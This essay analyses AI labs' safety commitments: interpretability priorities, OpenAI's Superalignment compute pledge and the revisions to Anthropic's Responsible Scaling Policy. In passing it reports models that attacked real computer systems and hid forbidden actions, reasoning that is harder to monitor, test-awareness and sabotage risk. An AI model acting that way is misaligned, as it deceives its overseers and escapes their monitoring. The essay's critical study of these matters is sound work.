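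In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses more on research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely had proved difficult, while work on translating its internals into text was progressing. The practical need for such research had also grown, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so staff who read its written reasoning may miss more. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was also harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Anthropic also needed to find out why its models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

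The team's tools now support monitors that Anthropic runs on live systems, although Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence. The team still does some basic research into how models think and how training shapes them.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) explained that the team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. The two labs' agreement would be stronger evidence if they had reached the same conclusion independently, but in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said the team was influenced by Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized that it was being tested.

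Both teams may have given up on full explanation too soon. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, mainly because of weak tools and flaws in the design of older networks. Researchers could make sense of almost no neurons in the last layer of one early image model, but with ordinary improvements to the design, 99 to 100 per cent of them are easy to interpret. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and understanding every neuron would still be a long way from understanding what billions of them do together.

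Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested single neurons on practical safety tasks as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So even if Cammarata is right about neurons, a lab that needs a monitor this year may do better with a trained classifier.

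### Do the plans explore or rationalise?

There is some truth in the cynical view that labs ask their researchers what they are already doing and publish the answer as a plan. Shah and colleagues gave priority to areas that already had experimental support, and to methods that fit easily into current training. Short timelines are a good reason for that choice, but a company that simply wanted to continue its current work would make the same one. Lindsey wrote that the Anthropic team's priorities had shifted over the past year, so the December document explained a change that had largely happened. This resembles what Langley and Lusiani call "self-knowledge".

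But people who only wanted to justify their existing work would rarely abandon any of it in public. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues wrote in their plan that interpretability still needed significant investment in basic science. Eight months later, three of the plan's core contributors, Nanda, Arthur Conmy and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, helped announce that their team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Hardly anyone outside the lab would have noticed if they had kept quiet.

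Google DeepMind only partly states what would prove it wrong. Shah and colleagues say that a different approach to building AI would force them to rethink everything, which is a clear condition. However, they do not say how many sudden improvements would be too many, so nobody can tell when that limit has passed. They are more specific about a danger they postponed, that a model's goals might drift as it learns while running. They name the ability to watch, which is learning new skills during use, but not the level at which they would act.

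Shah and colleagues' answers to critics are more impressive. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that self-improving AI could advance very suddenly. Shah and colleagues accept that this could happen in calendar time, even though it makes their own job harder. They dispute only whether AI's abilities would also leap ahead of the inputs to its development.

On the whole, research plans record a lab's exploration more than they cause it. Researchers learn from experiments and from one another and write the plan up later, which fits Mintzberg's account of formal planning. The plan still helps outsiders, who can see what the researchers used to believe and ask what changed.

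### Is a list of research directions a plan?

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers had all these kinds of research to look at, and they found no explicit safety strategy at any leading company. A critic can accept that each project is worthwhile and still ask why finishing them all would make superhuman AI safe. Suppose a lab has three safeguards, and each misses one attack in ten. If they fail independently, one attack in a thousand gets through. If a model that can beat one safeguard can beat all three, one in ten gets through. Readers can't tell from a list of safeguards which case is closer to the truth.

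Shah and colleagues call their approach "a roadmap rather than a solution", and their discussion of safety cases shows how much is missing. A lab can currently argue that a model isn't capable of causing severe harm, but they warn that this argument may soon stop working. The lab could then argue that its monitoring would catch harmful behavior, as long as the AI systems doing the monitoring aren't misaligned too. It is harder to argue that training gave the model the right goals, because nobody knows how to show that the training covered enough of the situations the model will face. They think researchers are far from understanding a model well enough to certify its outputs as safe.

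Mowshowitz (2026) makes a related criticism in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, arguing that the company looks great if the problems are hard but within reach of its methods, and that the outlook is grim for everyone if the problems are well beyond them. Researchers naturally choose projects they can make progress on, so a lab could succeed at every project and leave the hardest problem untouched.

Defenders reply that a more detailed plan would be falsely precise. Bowman warned that if Anthropic made its scaling policy too detailed too early, it might misjudge which work was important and commit itself to "needless costly busywork". Similarly, a lab that had promised in 2023 to explain a whole network by 2026 might have kept improving sparse autoencoders long after its researchers had found something more useful to do. Shah and colleagues add that safeguards are much easier to design once researchers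 know how a dangerous ability will arise.

This is a good argument against fixing methods and dates years in advance. But a lab should still say what it will do if a bet fails, since that takes no forecast. Bowman did this for interpretability in 2024, expecting that unless interpretability succeeded almost perfectly, the main evidence that safeguards were robust would come from experts and automated systems trying to break them. Anthropic now needs that fallback, which makes it more worrying that, before retiring its alignment goal in October, the company tested its alignment arguments less thoroughly than it had intended.

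## Pledges of money, compute and time

Thorough testing takes researchers' time and a great deal of computing power, or *compute*. A pledge of resources should be easy to keep, because a lab can hand over chips it already has, whereas it can't guarantee a research result. OpenAI made the best-known such pledge in July 2023, when it promised a fifth of its compute to research on controlling superhuman AI, but it closed the team at the centre of that research ten months later.

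### What makes a pledge binding

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people can gain by giving up some of their freedom. One of his examples is that companies can be sued. Few people would lend money to a company they couldn't sue, so the threat of a lawsuit makes its promises believable.

In *Commitment* (1991), the strategy scholar Pankaj Ghemawat looked at investments that are hard to reverse. A firm that builds a factory suited to only one product will probably keep making that product, because nobody else will pay much for the factory. Ghemawat added that firms often can't recover opportunities they passed up, that changing course takes time, and that staff resist it.

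As in the monitoring example, a firm keeps a pledge when the expected penalty for breaking it exceeds the gain. Schelling's approach raises the penalty, and Ghemawat's reduces the gain.

Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips and pledges 20,000 of them to safety research for a year. Demand for its products then rises sharply. The lab could now earn $30,000 from customers that year on each pledged chip, and it values the safety research it would do on each one at $12,000. By breaking the pledge, the lab would gain $18,000 a chip, or $360 million in total.

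If the lab made the pledge only on its website, its managers might expect bad publicity and resignations to cost $100 million, with an even chance that anybody finds out. The expected penalty of $50 million won't stop them from breaking the pledge. If the lab had instead signed a contract to pay a university $500 million for falling short, an even chance of enforcement would make the expected penalty $250 million, which is still too low. An auditor who raises the chance to 90 per cent raises the expected penalty to $450 million, which is enough to make the lab keep its pledge.

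The same contract could fail a year later. If each chip can then earn $45,000, the lab would gain $660 million by breaking a renewed pledge, which is more than the whole penalty. A better contract would charge the lab twice what the missing chips could have earned. That would remove any expected gain from breaking the pledge, however much the chips could earn, as long as the chance of enforcement is at least 50 per cent.

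The lab could also follow Ghemawat and put the safety chips in a separate building that can't serve customers. If reconnecting them cost $20,000 a chip, the lab would lose $2,000 that year on each one it reconnected, so the pledge would need no penalty.

Most AI chips are much easier to move, and a lab can take them away from safety research as quickly as OpenAI moved chips between models in August 2026. In the week after OpenAI restricted experiments on its Astra model for security reasons, the number of chips used for Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent. About 85 per cent of the freed capacity went to other models.

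### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set out a plan to solve, within four years, the main technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, would lead a new team. The team would build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human, check that the system was itself aligned, and then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work. It would also deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its checks caught them.

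OpenAI aimed to succeed within four years, by July 2027, and admitted that it might fail. But its standard for success was demanding, because it required evidence that would convince the machine-learning and safety community. Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. OpenAI will therefore probably miss the deadline.

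OpenAI worded its compute pledge in two ways on the same page. At the top, right after mentioning the new team, it dedicated 20 per cent of "the compute we've secured to date" to "this effort". Further down, it dedicated the compute "over the next four years" to the problem of aligning superintelligence, and said it expected many teams to contribute.

A person familiar with the team's work told Fortune that OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20 per cent. For a lab with 100,000 chips, the readings this person listed would work out roughly like this:

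| Reading | Chips in each of the first three years | Chips in the fourth year | Total in chip-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent every year | 20,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| 5 per cent every year | 5,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| 1 per cent at first, then the rest | 1,000 | 17,000 | 20,000 |

Under the most generous reading of the pledge, researchers would get four times as much compute as under the others. Under the last reading, the lab could do almost nothing for three years without breaking the pledge.

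People also disagreed about what the 20 per cent was a share of. If OpenAI's compute doubled every year, a fifth of what it had in July 2023 would be only 2.5 per cent of the total by July 2026. Yet the South China Morning Post reported that the project would take up a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, and its headline mentioned no cut-off date. OpenAI didn't give a number of chips, so outsiders couldn't work out the amount under any interpretation.

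### What the team received

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited six anonymous sources who said the team never got close to the promised 20 per cent. Its compute came out of the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. When the team asked for extra chips between budgets, senior executives routinely refused. In December 2023 the team published an experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas.

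In November 2023 Sutskever voted with other board members to fire Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever never went back to work at OpenAI, and the sources said the team had lost the only member with enough influence to get it compute. Five of them said the compute shortage then got worse, and another said it had existed from the start.

OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in mid-May 2024. Leike resigned the same week, writing that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then closed the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

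Anonymous former colleagues may bear grudges, but Leike made much the same complaint publicly. The sources also had a good reason to stay anonymous, since OpenAI's exit agreements at the time threatened leavers with the loss of their shares if they criticised the company. (Altman said OpenAI had never enforced this and would change the agreements.)

### OpenAI's account

OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company said it had moved the team's researchers into its wider research arm. That could help, because researchers who work beside the people training new models can apply their findings sooner. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to Leike's criticisms with a plan that put more weight on testing models under development than on theories about future ones.

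That summer, Senator Schatz's office (2024) published a letter in which senators asked whether OpenAI would honour its promise of 20 per cent of "its computing resources". OpenAI answered that it would, and that the promise had always covered safety work across the whole company. In a post on 1 August quoted by NDTV, Altman also described the promise as covering the entire company.

OpenAI is right that the compute was never meant for one team alone, since it wrote in 2023 that many teams would contribute. But it promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, and described its work on the safety of current models as separate. Counting all safety work makes the promise much easier to keep. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring system adds roughly 20 per cent to the cost of running the models it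 monitors. If such monitoring counts, OpenAI may well spend more than a fifth of its 2023 compute on safety by July 2027, even if little of that goes to aligning superintelligence.

### How the pledge did on the four tests

OpenAI used the announcement of its pledge to recruit machine-learning experts who had never worked on alignment. Those who joined knew what the team would try to do but were wrong about how many chips it would have. It's hard to say how many people the pledge attracted, because some of the team came from OpenAI's existing alignment group.

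There is fairly good evidence that the pledge also gave OpenAI legitimacy by making it look serious about safety. Less than three months after closing the team, the company was still citing the same 20 per cent to reassure senators. The departures had made critics much more suspicious by then, but there is little sign that customers or investors left over the missing compute.

The result is less clear for exploration. OpenAI had warned in 2023 that its research priorities would change as it learned. When Altman and Brockman later explained what they now wanted to emphasise, they didn't attribute the change to anything the team had discovered, so outsiders can't tell whether it came from research or from the falling-out over Altman's dismissal.

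OpenAI's pledge failed as a commitment while the team existed. The executives who refused to give the team the chips also controlled the budget, and nobody outside the company could see the budget. Any penalty came later, when people left. Fortune (2024) named eight more departures by late August, including John Schulman, another cofounder. But Schulman said publicly that OpenAI's leaders had supported alignment research, so not all the departures were a penalty for breaking the pledge.

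### What would have made it bind

OpenAI could have promised a measurable amount of compute, such as 20,000 chips of a particular type from 1 October 2023. It could also have made Leike the budget holder, with the right to use those chips without asking anyone. Instead, the team relied on Sutskever's influence and had nothing else to rely on when he stopped coming to work.

An outside recipient would have made enforcement more likely. A university with a contract for 2,000 chips will notice immediately if they don't arrive, and it can complain without putting anyone's shares at risk. But outsiders usually can't experiment on a lab's unreleased models, so the lab would still have to do some of the research itself and let an auditor check how much compute it used.

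The penalty could be money, or a rule that no large training run starts until safety researchers have received their share of compute for the quarter. Schelling also suggested that people who don't trust each other should break a large promise into small ones, so that each can test the other's good faith without risking much. If OpenAI had published the team's allocation every quarter, outsiders could have spotted the shortfall by the end of 2023.

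Quarterly targets would also have stopped OpenAI from leaving most of the compute until the fourth year. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In the baseline case, moving compute from customers to safety research early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the danger starts lower. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions and aren't forecasts. The advantage of starting early holds more generally, because what researchers learn in the first year can make every later year safer.

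Gan tested rules that commit a constant share of compute to safety research and found that a lab loses little by committing early, unless safety work also makes AI more capable. This weakens the usual objection to a binding pledge, which is that a lab can't know in advance how much compute safety research will need. The exception may be important, since Pachocki describes progress on alignment as "very intertwined with general AI progress". For instance, human feedback made early chatbots both better behaved and more useful. A sensible pledge would therefore fix the amount of compute, let researchers change what they use it for, and perhaps exclude work that the lab would have done anyway to improve its products.

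### The aim that outlived its budget

Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024 and continued to work on automating alignment research. OpenAI also kept the idea, writing in September 2026 that the automated AI researcher it hopes to build by March 2028 "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". Pachocki puts building this system, and working on alignment with it, first among the company's three priorities. He adds that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research in particular but considers self-improving AI and automated alignment research more urgent.

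In 2023 OpenAI set out to build an automated alignment researcher, but it now wants a general AI researcher that can do alignment among other things. It has strong commercial reasons to build that system with or without a safety budget. OpenAI's continued pursuit of an automated researcher suggests that the Superalignment team chose a promising direction, but it is poor evidence that the company will fund safety work that competes with its other goals. That will depend on how much of the automated researcher's time OpenAI gives to alignment, and it has promised only to keep investing "aggressively".

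### Later pledges with an amount

Several companies have since made pledges that are easier to check. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) describes a five-year pledge by the chipmaker, averaging $50 million a year, with British cloud companies supplying the compute. The pledge specifies an amount and a term, and its outside recipients will notice if nothing arrives. But it is set in dollars, so the amount of compute depends on what the cloud companies charge. Because the annual figure is an average, NVIDIA could also leave most of the spending until the end, much as OpenAI's wording allowed.

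OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety* announces $2 million for an outside research network. The network can easily confirm that the money has arrived, but the pledge is cheap for OpenAI to keep. At the rate its median researcher had reached by mid-August, nine researchers would use about $2 million worth of AI in a year.

Anthropic made a much larger pledge in October 2026. Park (2026), in *Anthropic Pledges 5% of Its Shares to a Public Benefit Fund*, notes that the first reports didn't identify who would run the fund, what it would pay for or when it would get the shares. At Anthropic's February valuation of $380 billion, the shares would be worth $19 billion. This could become the most binding of these pledges, because once an independent fund owns the shares, the company can't quietly take them back as it could with chips. Until then, the pledge has no recipient who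 could complain about a delay. The fund also might not spend anything on AI safety.

None of the three pledges reserves compute for safety research inside the lab that made it. Anthropic has come closest to making such a promise possible by measuring what it uses now. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's estimate for the week of 13 to 20 July. The 6 per cent isn't comparable with OpenAI's 20 per cent, because it is a share of research compute only and leaves out the compute that serves customers. If research took half of all Anthropic's compute, safety would get 3 per cent of the total.

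Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also sets out a plan to let independent evaluators inside the company monitor such figures. Anthropic hasn't promised any minimum for safety work. If it promised to stay above 6 per cent, it would have a measurable target and someone to check it, which OpenAI lacked in 2023. The evaluators would also have to stop Anthropic from meeting the target by relabelling ordinary product work as safety.

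## Conditional promises to stop or add safeguards

A *conditional commitment* is a promise of the form "if a model can do X, we will have safeguard Y or stop". Unlike a pledge of compute, which costs a company money whatever its models can do, it costs little until a model becomes dangerous. This makes it easy to agree on, because managers who expect dangerous AI next year and those who expect it in twenty years can accept the same rule. But outsiders may wait years to learn whether the company will keep the promise when doing so is expensive.

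Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the longest record of any conditional promise by an AI developer. In September 2023 the company promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, but it dropped that promise in February 2026.

### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic modelled its safety levels loosely on the American government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. It placed its models at the time at the second level, ASL-2. A model would need ASL-3 safeguards if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic defined those early signs as succeeding at half of a set of test tasks.

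A lab that tests for a dangerous ability only occasionally may discover that its model is well past the threshold. Anthropic therefore wanted its tests to give early warning. It measured progress in *effective compute*, roughly the computing power a model would have taken to train without improvements in method. It aimed to set the warning line at a sixth of the level that worried it, and to test after every fourfold increase. In the worst case, a model would cross the warning line just after a test. By the next test, its effective compute would have grown fourfold, and it would still have to grow by another half to reach the dangerous level.

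What happened after a warning depended on how ready the company was:

1. If the next level's security measures were ready, staff would activate them and continue training.
2. If they weren't, staff would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If so, they would write a better test, update the policy and carry on.
3. If the model really was close to the threshold, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined the next level and put its security measures in place.
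4. If the model had already passed the threshold, staff would lock down its weights, and senior managers would decide whether to delete them.

Before an ASL-3 model could be released, leading experts would have to spend at least dozens of hours on each subject trying to get dangerous help from it without succeeding.

Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay new models "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with these rules. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Customers could keep using the models they already had during that time.

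Anthropic wrote in the policy that other companies' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable. It reserved the right to loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. Even then, it would consult governments first and make its case publicly as far as possible.

### Eight revisions in three years

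| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version, with the promise to pause |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Temporary substitutes for missing safeguards; a wider exception for careless rivals; less frequent tests |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New thresholds; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Weaker requirements for protection against the company's own staff |
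| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | No implied promise to pause; Risk Reports and the roadmap |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | A statement that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | More power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust over outside reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | A new definition of the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | A new definition of the threshold for automated research; fewer staff guaranteed full Risk Reports |

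The first big revision, version 2.0, made a pause less likely. It let Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who manages the policy, approve quicker substitutes that gave the same level of assurance as a missing safeguard. For example, staff might store a model's weights on an isolated network while they finished the full security programme. Anthropic would still pause the training of equally capable models until ASL-3 security was ready. By May 2025 the company had dropped its promise about finances, but it still promised to run exercises for scenarios that included a pause.

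One change made the policy stricter by requiring Anthropic to argue that a model was far enough below a threshold. If Anthropic couldn't, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold.

The wider exception for rivals appeared in a footnote. Anthropic wrote that "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own model would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act. In 2023 the exception had required an imminent catastrophe, but from October 2024 one competitor without equivalent safeguards could be enough. Anthropic had also accepted the kind of comparison with rivals that it had ruled out a year earlier.

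### Admitted breaches and looser rules

Along with version 2.0, Anthropic published a review of its first year under the policy. It had found four shortfalls:

- Staff finished one round of tests three days late. Anthropic extended the interval from three months to six.
- They replaced the listed tests of autonomy with better ones without updating the policy, which one reading of an ambiguous passage required. Anthropic clarified the passage.
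- Some tests left out basic ways to get the best from a model, such as having it reason step by step. Anthropic began to track these gaps.
- Staff hadn't designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold safety margin. Anthropic dropped the figure, because nobody could yet measure such a margin with confidence.

The missing techniques matter most, because without them a model may perform below its real ability and score under the warning threshold. Anthropic thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. A three-day delay hardly matters, but the company responded by doubling the interval.

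Anthropic had a good reason to relax its rule on testing every three months, which it found had pushed teams to test often when they could have been improving the tests. So the policy was helping the company learn which rules work, but a company that relaxes the rules it has broken also makes its next review easier to pass. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the breaches, most of which outsiders could hardly have discovered.

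### Eight days before the safeguards went live

On 14 May 2025, while all its models were still at ASL-2, Anthropic issued version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which narrowed the ASL-3 security requirement. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time.

The older text required ASL-3 security to stop every employee from stealing model weights except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government. In the new text, Anthropic also excluded any employee who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. ASL-3 security still had to stop other employees, but they had the least opportunity to steal the weights.

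Anthropic explained that the weapons threat behind ASL-3 involved large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It considered a jailbreak a more likely cause of this than theft, and said few employees could steal the weights. This reasoning is reasonable but incomplete, because one employee who stole the weights and posted them online would have the same effect.

It isn't clear whether Anthropic couldn't meet the old standard or decided it wasn't worth meeting. The company disclosed the change and published a marked-up copy of the policy, but readers who had relied on the old standard had only eight days' notice.

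In March, Anthropic had withdrawn another promise, made in 2023, to define ASL-4 tests before it trained an ASL-3 model. Its stated reason was that dangerous abilities don't develop in neat levels. It defined two higher thresholds, for weapons development and automated research, but it never described the ASL-4 safeguards in detail.

### What the promise achieved

Anthropic credits the policy with its ASL-3 safeguards and judges that the burden of adding them was reasonable. The work was still substantial. In 2024 the company expected that ASL-3 security would require 5 to 10 per cent of its employees to work in security or related jobs.

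The policy made safeguards a condition of launching a model, so product managers who wanted to launch had a reason to help the safety teams. A date on a roadmap doesn't give them that reason. The stricter burden of proof probably helped too, since Anthropic activated the safeguards without being sure that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Anthropic might have built classifiers without the policy, because a terrorist attack planned with Claude would be ruinous for business.

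This was also the easy case, because Anthropic could keep its promise by adding safeguards, which cost far less than stopping. Its February 2026 account of the policy's successes includes no pause. The promise helped get affordable safeguards built on time, but there is no evidence that it could have stopped a profitable model.

### What version 3.0 changed

In version 3.0, Anthropic separated the measures it would take regardless of what its competitors did from those it thought the whole industry should take. Of the industry-wide measures, it wrote, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

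Anthropic recommends much stronger safeguards for the industry than it promises to adopt on its own for AI that could help a well-funded team make weapons far deadlier than COVID-19. On its own, it will apply safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses and advise governments on how to detect such threats. It recommends that the industry show that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak or steal a model. Meeting that standard would probably take roughly the fourth of the research organisation RAND's five security levels. Mowshowitz points out on thezvi that if the recommendations describe what safety requires, anything less is inadequate by Anthropic's own account.

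Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. In April 2026 it added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, and it now writes that it would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. This gives some indication of the company's intentions, but Anthropic faces no penalty if it considers a pause and decides against it.

### Risk Reports

Version 3.0 also introduced *Risk Reports*, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. A Risk Report is supposed to go beyond a system card by considering the tests, the safeguards and the ways a model might cause harm together, to judge how much risk remains overall. Anthropic must also explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk, and list any safeguards it has changed and any roadmap goals it has missed.

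The reports cover models used only inside the company if those models are significantly more dangerous than the ones in earlier reports. Williams and Freund consider this an advance, because an AI system can do harm before anyone sells it. They add that no other leading developer gives such a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed.

If Anthropic concludes that AI in general has become very dangerous but goes ahead partly because its own models add little to the danger, it must disclose in a report how its safeguards compare with its competitors', how much that comparison mattered, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide.

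Nothing in a Risk Report automatically stops a release. According to thezvi, Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, considers this an advantage because staff can describe dangers frankly without blocking a product. Mowshowitz agrees that this makes honest reports more likely but objects that the policy has no gate before release. He also worried that models come out roughly every two months, more often than the reports. Anthropic partly addressed this by requiring a shorter analysis whenever it releases a significantly more capable model.

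Anthropic has already reduced one form of scrutiny. Under version 3.0, it would share complete reports with all staff who had ordinary security clearance. Since July, it has had to share them with at least 200 employees, and the rest get a version with some details removed. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of the information. At the same time, it agreed to disclose each redaction in the public version.

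### The case for a weaker promise

Anthropic mainly argues that no company can make AI safe alone. If it paused while others continued, it says, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose much of its ability to do safety research.

A pause could backfire. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if a careful lab is first to build very powerful AI, and 20 per cent if a careless rival is. If each is equally likely to be first, the overall risk is 15 per cent. Now suppose the careful lab pauses, which halves its own risk to 5 per cent but reduces its chance of being first to one in five. The overall risk rises to 17 per cent.

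The idea that a lone pause might not help dates back to the policy's beginnings. Paul Christiano, whose work helped inspire the policy, argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that developers should plan for a pause and be open about the possibility. But he thought a pause on large training runs in the West alone would have mixed effects on the risk of catastrophe if companies kept making new chips.

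The second argument, as Williams and Freund describe it, is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could lead to very expensive safeguards or even a pause. If staff think there's about an even chance that a model has crossed the threshold, and saying yes would delay a launch worth $1 billion, managers will look hard for flaws in the tests. They will be less tempted to do so if saying yes only means writing a longer report.

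Anthropic also thought it might be impossible to reach the highest levels alone. RAND considers its fifth security level, meant to stop the most capable governments, "currently not possible". Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet. It rightly refused, judging that this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

### The objections

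Williams and Freund agree that the collective problem is real, but they think a pause could have helped solve it. If Anthropic had given up revenue to stop building its models, few people would have doubted that it thought they were dangerous, and other companies or governments might have acted. Publishing a report that the risk is unacceptable won't have the same effect if the company keeps building.

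Suppose, in the numerical example, that a pause might persuade governments to impose safeguards on everyone, cutting the overall risk to 5 per cent. Pausing is then safer than continuing if the chance of persuading them is above one in six. Nobody knows the real chance. In February, Anthropic thought the political climate was against regulation, so it probably would have put the chance fairly low.

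When the people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold would lose money by saying so, they may not decide honestly. A company can reduce that loss or give the decision to somebody else. Anthropic mostly reduced the loss. Outsiders can now review some of its reports, but they can't declare that a model has crossed a threshold.

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic promises "a strong argument" for safety in some situations and then judges the argument itself. A company that badly wants to release a model can usually find an argument that convinces it. The old levels at least listed some required measures, so Anthropic would have had to take them or admit that it hadn't. Anthropic replies that fixed lists of controls are too rigid for abilities nobody has seen yet. Both could be right about different dangers, since it is easier to specify how to protect weights from thieves than how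 to control a model that deceives its testers.

Williams and Freund fear that other labs will copy the retreat and weaken their promises without adding the new reports. They also think Anthropic should push harder for regulation, since its own argument implies that only rules for everyone can solve the problem.

### Was the old promise ever binding?

In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky argues that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He admits that people could easily get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast".

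The first point is correct, because the board had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before changing the policy but didn't need its agreement. The second is less accurate for the policy's first year. The 2023 text had only the emergency exception, and Anthropic described its main requirements as "difficult, binding constraints", so someone who joined in early 2024 because of the promise to pause had understood it correctly.

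After October 2024, a careful reader could have found the wider exception. But in May 2025 Anthropic introduced the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophe without adequate safeguards, and left the exception in a footnote. In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter quotes an earlier description of such commitments, in which developers would delay their models if necessary, and thinks it would be odd if that had meant "unless other groups are not also delaying". Williams and Freund think Anthropic gave the impression that its promise was binding and failed to correct that impression.

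Anthropic lost some people's trust when it dropped the promise, including that of recruits who had relied on it. No outsider could fine the company or block the change, and there is little sign that customers left because of it. Dropping the promise probably hurt Anthropic far less than halting development for months would have.

The timing of the changes suggests that the promise was weakest just before it would have applied. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, but that this was becoming harder to rule out. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to make a formal case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a much higher one. Anthropic had already done some of the work for such a case by publishing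 a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. The 2025 change to the insider security requirement also came just before that requirement took effect.

As with the late changes to roadmap goals, staff may simply have looked most closely at the rules that were about to apply. But a rule that a company can change just before it applies gives little protection against the company changing its mind.

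### Is an honest weak promise better?

Williams and Freund think Anthropic had three options: keeping the promise and pausing, keeping it and using the exception, or dropping it and explaining why. They prefer the last, partly because using the exception would have tempted the company to play down how much risk its models added. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

People rely on a lab's promise to stop when they make decisions. A government that believes a lab will stop by itself may put off writing a law, and a researcher who believes the same may turn down a better job. An accurate weak promise lets both make better decisions, though it would have been more useful in 2024, before so many people had made their choices.

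A strong promise that is likely to be broken can still do some good before then. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards exist partly because staff took the requirement seriously. Even if the company had only a one-in-four chance of keeping its promise to pause when the conditions were met, some managers would still have prepared to pause. Mowshowitz worries that without the promise, Anthropic will no longer maintain the ability to pause. A company whose contracts and finances depend on continuing may find it hard to stop even if it wants to.

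Anthropic could also have made a smaller promise that it could keep, such as agreeing to stop training for up to 90 days if a safeguard was missing and letting an outside body confirm when the condition applied. That would have limited how far it fell behind rivals, while still showing them and governments that it was willing to lose some ground for safety. A 90-day pause wouldn't have helped if the missing safeguard took two years to build.

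In November 2026, Anthropic paused releases of new advanced models for safety reasons, even though it had already dropped its general promise to do so. This suggests that critics underrated the company's intentions. It also suggests that a unilateral pause was less impractical than the argument for version 3.0 implied, although a company loses less ground to competitors by pausing releases than by pausing training.

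### What other labs' promises allow when rivals are careless

OpenAI also added an exception based on what rivals do to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind's 2025 framework makes some of its protections depend on what the rest of the industry does.

| Policy | When the clause applies | What it allows or requires |
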